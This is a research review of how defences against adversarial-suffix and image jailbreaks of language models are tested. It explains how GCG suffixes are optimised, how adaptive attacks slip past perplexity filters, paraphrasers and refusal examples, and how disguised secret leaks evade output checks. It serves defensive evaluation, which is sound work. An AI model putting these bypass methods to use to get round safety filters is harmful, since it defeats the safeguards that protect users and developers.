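# Testing defences against adversarial suffix and image jailbreaks of language models

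## Suffix attacks, image attacks and how defences are scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as the text of a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, often using role-play or an invented scenario. Since 2023, researchers have also produced them by automated search. An adversarial suffix is a string found by such a search, usually gibberish to a human reader, that the attacker appends to a harmful request. An image jailbreak uses a picture given to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

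Researchers have proposed many defences against these attacks, and many of their papers report that almost no attacks get through. How to interpret that result depends on which attacks the researchers tried, how many times they tried them, and who or what judged whether an attack had worked.

Papers on jailbreaks often also cover a related problem, prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user.

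### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard suffix attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. At the time, automatic search had mostly failed against safety-trained models, and some researchers had said in print that they could not make it work reliably.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automated search needs a number to push down, and "a harmful answer" is not a number. Zou and colleagues used a stand-in: an opening phrase for the answer that agrees to help and restates the request. If $r$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $t$ the target opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

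$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s),$$

which is small when the model is likely to begin its answer with $t$. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will carry on and comply. The restatement matters because a suffix that only had to draw out an agreeable first word could do so by changing the subject, and the model would then happily answer some other question.

GCG starts from a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens. At each step it computes a gradient, which estimates how replacing any one token in the suffix with any other in the vocabulary would change the loss. The estimate is rough, so GCG uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each position. It then picks 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. By default it repeats this for 500 steps, which takes 256,000 queries to the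 model per suffix. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists the same figure for the attack on its leaderboard.

Most of these components already existed. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used gradients in the same way but chose one position in advance at each step, while GCG considers swaps at every position. With the same number of model runs per step, AutoPrompt got the small open model Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix across 25 requests. It then worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and on 84% of them for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with more safety training.

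GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on some closed ones. Over 388 requests, at least one of a handful of suffixes succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. This is called transfer, and it is erratic. In one of their runs, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the search, then declined while the loss on the source models was still falling, which looks like overfitting. So a suffix may fail against a new target for reasons unrelated to the target's defences.

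### Jailbreaks through an image

Most research on attacking multimodal models involves images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies, of which 58 involved images or video. The attacks in that group that try to elicit forbidden content use images in quite different ways.

In one kind of image attack, the attacker changes the pixels of an ordinary picture, within a set bound, by amounts that a person would hardly notice. The attacker chooses the changes using a loss much like GCG's. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a typical bound in older research on image classifiers was 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Jain and colleagues describe work in which a single optimised picture worked as a jailbreak for many different requests.

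Another image attack puts text in the picture and needs no optimisation. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) took the key phrase out of a written question, printed it in black letters on a white background, and reworded the question to refer to the image instead. On questions about illegal activity, the open vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with about 5% of the purely written questions and 79% of those with the phrase in the picture.

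A picture can also convey the harmful meaning through what it depicts. Liu and colleagues tested this by having an image generator illustrate the key phrase, and found a much weaker effect. The success rate was 23% on illegal activity, and on malware and pornography it was lower than with text alone. Their pictures were simple, though. Jain and colleagues report a later attack that builds a realistic scene to supply the harmful context and reaches high success rates on models the attacker can only query.

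Liu and colleagues suspect that a relevant picture engages the part of the system that joins vision to language, which developers usually train without safety examples, but they did not test this directly. The kind of attack also affects which defences work. A program that smooths away fine noise may well destroy a pixel attack, but it leaves a phrase in large black letters legible.

Attackers can also optimise an image and text together. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked better than changing either alone, and they point out that the combination can be harmful even when each part looks benign on its own. Separate text and image filters may therefore both miss the attack.

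Pixel attacks have a large advantage over suffix attacks because pixel values are nearly continuous. When a pixel's brightness changes very slightly, the gradient is a good guide to the effect. The attacker can adjust all the pixels at once and correct errors at the next step. A 300-by-300 colour picture has 270,000 values to adjust, compared with 20 token slots in a GCG suffix. Tokens have no intermediate values, so the gradient's estimate of a swap's effect may be badly off, which is why GCG has to run the model on 512 candidates at every step. Zou and colleagues add that earlier attacks on image-reading models often needed to target only the first token of the answer, whereas their text attack had to target a whole opening phrase.

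Rando and colleagues write that automated attacks on image classifiers beat people and consistently found the worst cases, whereas people still find text jailbreaks that automated attacks miss. If a standard automated attack never succeeds against a text defence, that is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works than the same result would be for an image defence.

### Where a defence acts

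*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into those that alter the model and those that add safety measures around it. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for both text and image models, grouping defences by whether they act on the prompt, the output or the model's parameters.

The simplest defence is to place a protective instruction, or a string found by optimisation, next to the user's message. Liu and colleagues tried a plain instruction to refuse malicious questions, and successful attacks on their own benchmark dropped significantly. The likely weakness is that protective text and attack text reach the model through the same channel, and nothing forces the model to rank one above the other.

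A defender can instead filter or rewrite the prompt before the model reads it. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, so it can catch gibberish suffixes but is less likely to catch fluent jailbreaks. Paraphrasing the prompt or making small random changes to it is meant to disrupt attack strings that work only with their exact tokens.

The counterparts for images are purifiers, which alter an incoming picture to try to remove hidden changes, and detectors, which try to recognise and block attacks.

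The last defence is a check on the output, in which a second model or a set of rules reads the answer and withholds it if it looks harmful. Its advantage is that it only has to recognise a harmful answer, not the attack that produced it. Mazeika and colleagues relay the objection that a jailbroken model can help the user evade the check, for instance by writing its answer in code.

All of these defences can reach a perfect score by blocking everything. Each therefore also needs an over-refusal rate, which is how often the system turns down harmless requests. A near-zero attack success rate is hard to interpret without it.

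### What an attack success rate counts

Most tests take their harmful requests from a few public collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. HarmBench has 400 text behaviours and another 110 that come with an image. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic for measuring over-refusal. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 topics with 1,680 questions, each in three image versions, for a total of 5,040 text-image pairs. Newer collections record more about each item. In *MME-Safety*, for example, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) label severity and how well the text and the image each conceal the intent, because they find the single metrics of earlier benchmarks too crude.

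The usual score is the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{for some } t \le K,\; J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big].$$

The attacker gets up to $K$ attempts at each of $n$ requests. The model's response to attempt $t$ at request $q_i$ is $y_{it}$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if it counts that response as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks, while the formula gives the share of goals that the attacker reached in at least one attempt. Two papers can both report an "attack success rate" but measure different things.

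Some requests that evaluations label harmful are not. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 prompts from one large evaluation and found a request for tips on using dating apps listed under adult content. Only one of the ten prompts on political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the full set without any attack. MM-SafetyBench has a milder form of this problem. It includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 92% of the financial questions when they were given as text without an image. An average over all 13 topics mixes these requests with ones the model normally refuses.

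A paper's table may list "GCG" without giving the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues ran 250, half the default. Authors may also pool attacks and count the attack on a request as successful if any variant works. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives this as one of several versions of the scoring formula. On GPT-4, Zou and colleagues' best single suffix had a 34.5% success rate, and pooling raised it to 46.9%.

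**Attempts.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on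 that model.

For a defence the arithmetic runs the other way. A test with one attempt per request can come out at or near zero for a system that would lose most of the same requests to a user willing to press the button a hundred times. (And a zero over a small set of requests has statistical limits of its own.)

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the response for phrases typical of refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful when the response contains none of about thirty such phrases. This method can count useless responses as successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got a success rate of 96.0% from a phrase list, but 2.7% from a language model that graded how specific and convincing the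 answers were. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English.

### What the attacker sees and knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. In the black-box setting with scores, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs, which is enough to tell whether a small change to the prompt helped. In the strictest black-box setting, the attacker sees only the finished text. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box case, common with images, in which a closed product contains an open component, such as a published image encoder, and the attacker optimises against that component.

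Attacks also differ in whether they are tailored to the defence, which is separate from how much access the attacker has. A static attack set is a fixed collection of prompts or images made earlier, without reference to the defence under test. A transferred attack is one that the attacker optimised on another system, often the same model with the defence switched off, and then tried on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence, or feedback from it, to look for inputs that get past it. Chao and colleagues state that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If 2% of them get through, the worst case is at least 2% and could be 100%. The same reasoning applies to static sets.

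Running standard GCG directly against a defended model is a borderline case of adaptive testing. The search gets feedback from the defence but keeps its standard objective and budget. Nasr and colleagues do not accept this as an adaptive test, and their objection is reasonable. If the defence rewrites every prompt at random, for instance, the loss GCG measures on one copy is a poor guide to the loss on the next, and the search can stall even though a slightly modified search would succeed.

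The demand for adaptive attacks comes from a principle in cryptography, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues add that the attacker should have ample computing power, since the aim is to learn whether the defence works at all. They accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, but not ones that an attacker could break with a few days of rented processors.

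The same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers, where an adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a program misclassify it. Researchers published many defences at the leading conferences, and Nasr and colleagues recount that others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. The defences were often robust only to the particular attacks in their papers. The same happened with defences against tampering with training data and with methods for making models forget. Rando and colleagues note that even the narrow problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, although it has a clear definition of success and a strict limit on what the attacker can do. Jailbreaks have neither, since the attacker can use any text.

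The comparison can be disputed. Rando and colleagues record the view that jailbreaks may be the easier problem, since a defender only has to stop certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must label every picture correctly. They also mention the view that a stack of imperfect measures may be secure enough in practice. Even if either view is right, static tests are no more informative. A defence that only makes jailbreaks slower and more expensive could still be worth having, but to show that, its developers would need to report how much time and money a successful attack takes when the attacker knows about the defence.

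## Prompt filters tested on one forbidden word

A jailbreak can get past a defence in two ways. The defence's definition of harm may not cover the harmful answer, or the definition may be good enough but the defence fails to enforce it. Tests on real harmful requests don't separate these two failures, because nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) rules out the first failure by using an exact definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains "purple" or "Purple" and safe otherwise.

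Kim and colleagues divide a defence into two stages, definition and enforcement. $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the set of outputs that really are unsafe, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the set that the defence treats as unsafe. For real harms the sets differ, and an attacker can aim for outputs in $\mathcal{D}^*$ that $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ leaves out. In the Purple Problem the sets are identical, so any unsafe output that gets through is a failure of enforcement. A few lines of code could enforce the rule perfectly by searching each answer for the word "purple". Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether defences that retrain the model or work on the prompt could do as well.

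Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions on 17 topics, all likely to draw out the word "purple", such as which basketball team has purple as an official colour. They kept 285 for testing. The defended models were three small open ones: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and Llama-IT, a version of Meta's first Llama trained to follow instructions. The defence success rate is the share of prompts on which the model avoided the word. Undefended Vicuna scored 10.9%. The attacker had the advantage of white-box access. The defender had an advantage too, since Kim and colleagues discarded defended models only if they had obviously degenerated, for example into gibberish.

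Kim and colleagues first trained three models on pairs of answers with and without the word, after which all three avoided it on 100% of the test questions. With a GCG suffix attached to the question, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers then tried adversarial training, adding GCG suffixes to half the questions in the training data. The retrained models avoided the word 100% of the time against new suffixes that GCG had found using the earlier versions. When GCG searched against the retrained models themselves, Llama-IT fell to 8.7% and Vicuna to 0%.

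Llama-2-chat was harder to break. It withstood the new search as long as the attack kept the model's usual chat format. Its defence success rate fell to 7.7% only when Kim and colleagues removed the format, which the user of a hosted chatbot normally cannot do. With the format in place, the closest they got was output with odd capitalisation, such as "PUrPLE", which the rule counts as safe. Even this definition is therefore perfect only because the experiment stipulates it, and it would not satisfy someone who wanted the model never to name the colour.

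Retraining also increased the computation that attacks needed. GCG broke the original Llama-IT with 20 tokens and 100 steps, but needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. That is still within reach of anyone who can rent a processor, since a suffix took an average of 12 hours on one graphics card across all the attacks. As a side effect, the training reduced how often Vicuna avoided the French word for purple on French questions, from 99.6% to 24.6%.

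### Three defences that work on the prompt

Kim and colleagues next put three prompt defences in front of the trained models. One was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula for a text $W$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

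Here $\Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. GCG's loss does not reward readable text, so it produces sequences of tokens that almost never occur in ordinary writing, and the perplexity rises sharply. Kim and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among the ordinary questions, so the filter blocked none of those and caught every standard GCG suffix.

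In the paraphrase defence, ChatGPT reworded each message before the defended model read it. The third defence adds protective text, written by hand, to the prompt. Kim and colleagues placed four short exchanges before the user's question, each with a question about purple and a reply declining to answer.

The table gives defence success rates in per cent, first against GCG suffixes made without regard to the prompt defence and then against the best adaptive attack.

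| Model | Defence | Standard suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | Paraphrase | 100 | 10.2 |
| Llama-IT | Refusal examples | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-IT | Perplexity filter | 100 | 0 |
| Vicuna | Paraphrase | 100 | 37.5 |
| Vicuna | Refusal examples | 100 | 6.7 |
| Vicuna | Perplexity filter | 100 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-chat | Paraphrase | 99.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama-2-chat | Refusal examples | 1.8 | 0 |
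| Llama-2-chat | Perplexity filter | 100 | 24.2 |

Simple adaptive attacks satisfied the rules of both the perplexity filter and the paraphraser while the suffix reached the model intact. Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so it can be low even when one short stretch is extremely improbable. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any ordinary question, so moving the threshold would not have helped. The paraphraser is itself a language model that follows instructions, and the attackers worded their message so that it left the suffix unchanged. Only the refusal examples on Vicuna required a new search, which Kim and colleagues started from a suffix that already worked without the examples.

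The refusal examples failed on two of the three models even against attacks that had not been adapted to them. They scored 100% on Vicuna, so a team that tested only that model would have missed the failure. Results for a plain instruction never to output the word varied just as much between models. Against standard suffixes, the instruction scored 86.3% on Llama-2-chat and under 3% on the other two models. A new search with the instruction in place reduced the Llama-2-chat score to 0.7%.

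Kim and colleagues conclude that if these methods cannot enforce a ban on one word, they are unlikely to enforce a subtler definition of harm. That is plausible, but the Purple Problem may be harder than ordinary refusal. A model can refuse a request for malware in its first sentence, whereas it has to avoid a common word at every token of an otherwise helpful answer to a question that suggests the word. The models were also small, and the attacker could see their weights. The narrower result, that a defence can score 100% against standard suffixes but near zero in the true worst case, doesn't depend on the comparison with ordinary refusal.

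### A stricter perplexity filter

The averaging weakness has an obvious remedy, which is to score the prompt in short windows and reject it if any one window is too improbable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had already tried this in 2023, with windows of ten tokens. The windowed filter caught every standard GCG prompt on all five models in the test. Its authors then attacked it themselves, by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises:

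$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours readable text. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack nearly always passed a filter on the whole prompt but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. At higher values of $\alpha$, the jailbreak stopped working. The paper suggests that text might therefore be easier to defend than images, but warns that better optimisers could change this.

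Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) write in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that the earlier result gave a false sense of security. Their filter, which uses no neural network, scores windows of eight tokens by how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a trillion-token collection of text, and it lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. It reduced the success rate of unadapted GCG to close to zero. They then restricted the attacker's search to candidates that passed the filter, instead of combining both goals in one loss. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell only from 28% without the filter to 24% with it. A stronger attack called PRS, which combines a written template with random search, fell from 89% to 82%.

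Filtering helped Llama-2-7B the most. On 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with one. The windowed filter from 2023 gave the same 62%, although beating it took about seven times as much computation as attacking the unfiltered model. The two papers disagree about how to view the extra computation. *Baseline Defenses* argues that computation is the real constraint on attackers, so a defence is useful if it dramatically increases the amount they need. Boreiko and colleagues warn that testers may run out of computation and wrongly conclude that an attack is impossible. Both can be right, but a sevenfold increase isn't dramatic when an attacker only has to find the attack once.

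A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt is still easy to evade. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on malicious documents planted for a model to retrieve. The documents initially stood out from clean text, but a trivial change that preserved their meaning brought their perplexity below the clean average.

### When the benchmark's judge is also the filter

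None of the defences described so far checks the model's output, the only place where the purple rule is easy to apply. Kim and colleagues asked how checking outputs would affect results on real safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has a judge that decides which outputs count as harmful, and this gives it a working definition of harm, whether or not anyone has checked that definition. A defender can run the judge on every output and replace whatever it flags with a refusal.

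This approach was tested on the toxicity part of DecodingTrust, a benchmark that counts an output as toxic when Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, rates it above 0.5. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude, had toxicity rates between 32% and 92%. Using Perspective API as the filter reduced all five rates to 0%. The filter did not change any of the models' scores on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

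The filter scores zero because it is the same program as the judge, so it blocks everything the judge would flag, whatever the attacker does. A perfect score on such a benchmark therefore shows only agreement with the judge, even when a defence achieves it by a more sophisticated method. Kim and colleagues worry that researchers who compete on these benchmarks will end up reproducing the judge's definition, including its mistakes. They still think output filtering should be included as a baseline. However, the extra check takes time, and a system that waits to check a finished answer cannot show it word by word.

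The HarmBench classifier, used as the filter on Llama-2-chat, wrongly rejected 64.3% of the model's answers to 300 SQuAD questions. The model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, fell from 51.7 to 16.8. The classifier even marked "Switzerland and the Netherlands" as harmful when it was the answer to a question about where the first Huguenot emigrants went.

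Boreiko and colleagues tested the same classifier on the kind of text it was designed for. Two of them labelled 2,000 model responses to HarmBench requests by hand. The classifier wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless responses and missed 18% of the harmful ones, while JailbreakBench's judge missed 42%. A classifier that works tolerably on such text can therefore be useless as a filter on everyday traffic, and a defender would not learn this from the classifier's own benchmark.

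### An exact check that guards secrets

A password has an exact definition. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker and the target model both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, reworking those that had come closest to extracting a secret.

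The nine configurations ranged from no defence to every defence combined. Most seemed strong in the first 25 rounds. With security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, for instance, only 0.4% of attacks leaked harmless fragments, but this defence failed almost completely at round 277. Screening incoming messages with fixed patterns and a language-model classifier worked for 39 rounds. Only the two configurations with an output check in application code withstood the attacks. That check blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, and Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They also describe the stress test as six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total, so the smaller number may be per configuration. When they removed the check from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something.

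The result fits the Purple Problem very well, perhaps too well, because Deep and colleagues scored leaks with nearly the same test that the filter applies. They searched responses for the secrets and for runs of words from the system prompt. A response that spelled out a secret in code would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak, a limit they acknowledge near the end of the paper. As with DecodingTrust, the scoring nearly guarantees the zero, which mainly confirms that the filter ran as intended. Several of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing and which the paper recommends.

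Other researchers have scored the encoded leaks. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied prompt injection against an agent that held a secret while it read a hostile web page. Their first guard blocked any outgoing message containing the literal secret, so they call its 0% leak rate against plain-text attacks "the definition restated". When the page asked for the secret in disguised form, GPT-4o leaked it in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it. A second guard, which decoded the expected disguises, reduced the rate to 0%. With disguises that guard was not built to decode, the secret leaked in 33.3% of trials, the same rate as with no guard. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) uses a language model to decode suspicious outputs before measuring the leak, which seems a minimum requirement for such a test.

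A public contest evaluated output filtering against adaptive human attackers two years before Deep and colleagues wrote that nobody had done so. In the contest, described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), teams protected a six-character secret with a system prompt, a filter written in Python and a filter run by a language model. An attack succeeded if the attacker submitted the correct secret, so disguised leaks counted. Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once but succeeded in only 4% of about 137,000 conversations, so counting attempts instead of broken defences can make a filter look safe.

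Rahman and Kim did find defences that worked, none of which searched the message for traces of the secret. One let the agent send data only to listed destinations. Another split the agent in two, so that the part reading the web page never had the secret. The destination list has no counterpart for jailbreaks, because the forbidden answer goes to the user who asked for it. The closest equivalent to splitting the agent would be a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

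### Harms that no exact rule defines

Instructions for a weapon have no fixed wording to search for. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A program can always check a syntactic rule, but text that passes may still carry forbidden content in another form. They argue that a filter that sees only the output cannot enforce semantic rules. For any harmful text and any harmless one, some reversible code turns the first into the second. If the model can apply that code and the user can undo it, the user can recover the harmful text from the harmless one. Because the filter cannot know which codes the user knows, it would have to block the harmless text too. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

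This worst case is rather unlikely, because a user who could choose a code that turned a particular harmful answer into a particular innocent one would already need to know the harmful answer. Practical codes are simple and tend to produce odd-looking output. The theorem covers only filters on the output, and a filter that also reads the conversation may detect the user's request for the code, though Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging such instructions has its own theoretical limits. Their other argument is harder to dismiss. A user can ask for several harmless components in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, without any single output breaking a rule.

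The success of exact output checks only partly extends to harmful content. Checking the answer still has an advantage over checking the prompt, but while a string search can perfectly enforce a ban on "purple", detecting harmful answers requires a judge of meaning. That judge will miss some harmful answers, block some harmless ones and give attackers a new target. Debenedetti and colleagues expected filtering to become harder in this way after seeing it fail on a known six-character string. Developers have since trained classifiers to filter outputs, and experiments are needed to determine how well these hold up.

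Prompt filters still have some value even though they fail under adaptive attack. A perplexity filter takes very little extra compute because, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. The filter stops people who paste in a published suffix unchanged, and it makes other attackers work harder for a somewhat lower success rate. It has almost no effect on attacks in readable language, as the Gemini tests confirmed. Combining defences can help even when each one is flawed. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the combined defence without its output check leaked only minor fragments over 5,000 attacks, while each of its parts, tested alone, eventually leaked nearly everything.

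How much a perplexity filter inconveniences ordinary users depends on how strict it is and on what happens to the prompts it flags. Boreiko and colleagues found that a threshold passing only 95% of ordinary text held the success rate of the PRS attack to about 25% on Llama-2-7B, but few providers would turn away one harmless message in twenty. The windowed filter in *Baseline Defenses* flagged about one in eleven. *Baseline Defenses* calls outright rejection at such rates untenable and suggests sending flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered answer quality by 10% to 15% in the paper's tests, but would then affect only the flagged prompts. False alarms also fall unevenly, because code, web addresses and mathematics tend to have high perplexity. When Boreiko and colleagues translated HarmBench requests into other languages, their filter, built on mostly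 English text, rejected none of the Chinese versions, 29% of the German and 69% of the Finnish.

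## SmoothLLM and erase-and-check: testing many altered copies of a prompt

Perplexity filters rely on GCG suffixes looking like gibberish. Most of these suffixes also stop working when a few characters change. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly altered a tenth of the characters in GCG suffixes, and the attack success rate on the open model Vicuna fell from 98% to around 1%. They based their defence, SmoothLLM, on this fragility. A month earlier, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) had proposed erase-and-check, which deletes text from the prompt instead of changing characters at random.

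Both defences come with a mathematical guarantee that depends on an assumption about what an attack looks like. If that assumption holds, the evidence for their low attack success rates seems to go beyond a list of failed attacks.

### The SmoothLLM vote

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the incoming prompt, typically ten. In each copy it picks characters at random, often 5% or 10% of them, and replaces them with random letters, digits or symbols. (Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous stretch.) Because the location of any suffix is unknown, the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, including the request. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers. Otherwise it returns one of the answers marked as not jailbroken.

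Robey and colleagues' judge for GCG attacks only checks for refusal phrases, so it marks every helpful answer as jailbroken, even an answer to a harmless question. The vote is therefore between answering and refusing, which is why SmoothLLM can return an answer marked as jailbroken. Chao and colleagues instead put Llama Guard, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, inside SmoothLLM. A developer with such a classifier could withhold whatever it flags. This is the output filter of the previous section, and it needs one run of the model instead of ten.

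The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces $M$ characters per copy. The probability $\alpha$ that a copy fails to jailbreak the model is then the probability that at least $k$ of the replacements land in the suffix:

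$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

This leaves out a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ as the first factor, which can't be right because the probabilities would no longer add up to one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the correct form. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies fail:

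$$P(\text{defence succeeds})=\sum_{N/2\,\le\, j\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of a copy's characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix stops working after eight changes, each copy has roughly a 20% chance of jailbreaking the model. The attacker needs at least six of ten copies to succeed, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

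The vote stops fragile suffixes but is much weaker against attacks that survive small edits. By the same calculation, if each altered copy jailbreaks the model with probability 0.6, six or more succeed about 63% of the time, and at 0.8 the figure is 97%. Above about 0.58, the vote helps the attacker, because the attack is more likely to win the vote than to succeed on any one copy.

Even the 0.6% applies to a single submission. SmoothLLM makes new random changes every time, so an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times would have about a 47% chance of getting through at least once.

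### How suffixes vary

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption by changing more and more characters in GCG suffixes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate fell gradually rather than dropping to zero at a particular number of changes. It roughly followed the curve $0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, where $k$ is the number of characters changed. On this curve, about 4% of attacks still work after six changes, and the rate levels off at slightly over 1%.

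They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that after $k$ or more changes a suffix still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version of their guarantee, this multiplies $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. Their example is an organisation that wants to stop 95% of GCG-style attacks on this model and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve gives $k=6$, and ten copies are typically enough.

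The new assumption is more realistic, but the curve is an average over many suffixes, while the formula for the vote requires a separate figure for each suffix. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every alteration and the other nineteen never do. The average survival rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts that the attacker wins about three votes in a million. The attacker actually wins one vote in twenty, because the one suffix that survives wins every time. The guarantee also assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. It is closer to a summary of the sampled suffixes than to a limit on what an attacker could find.

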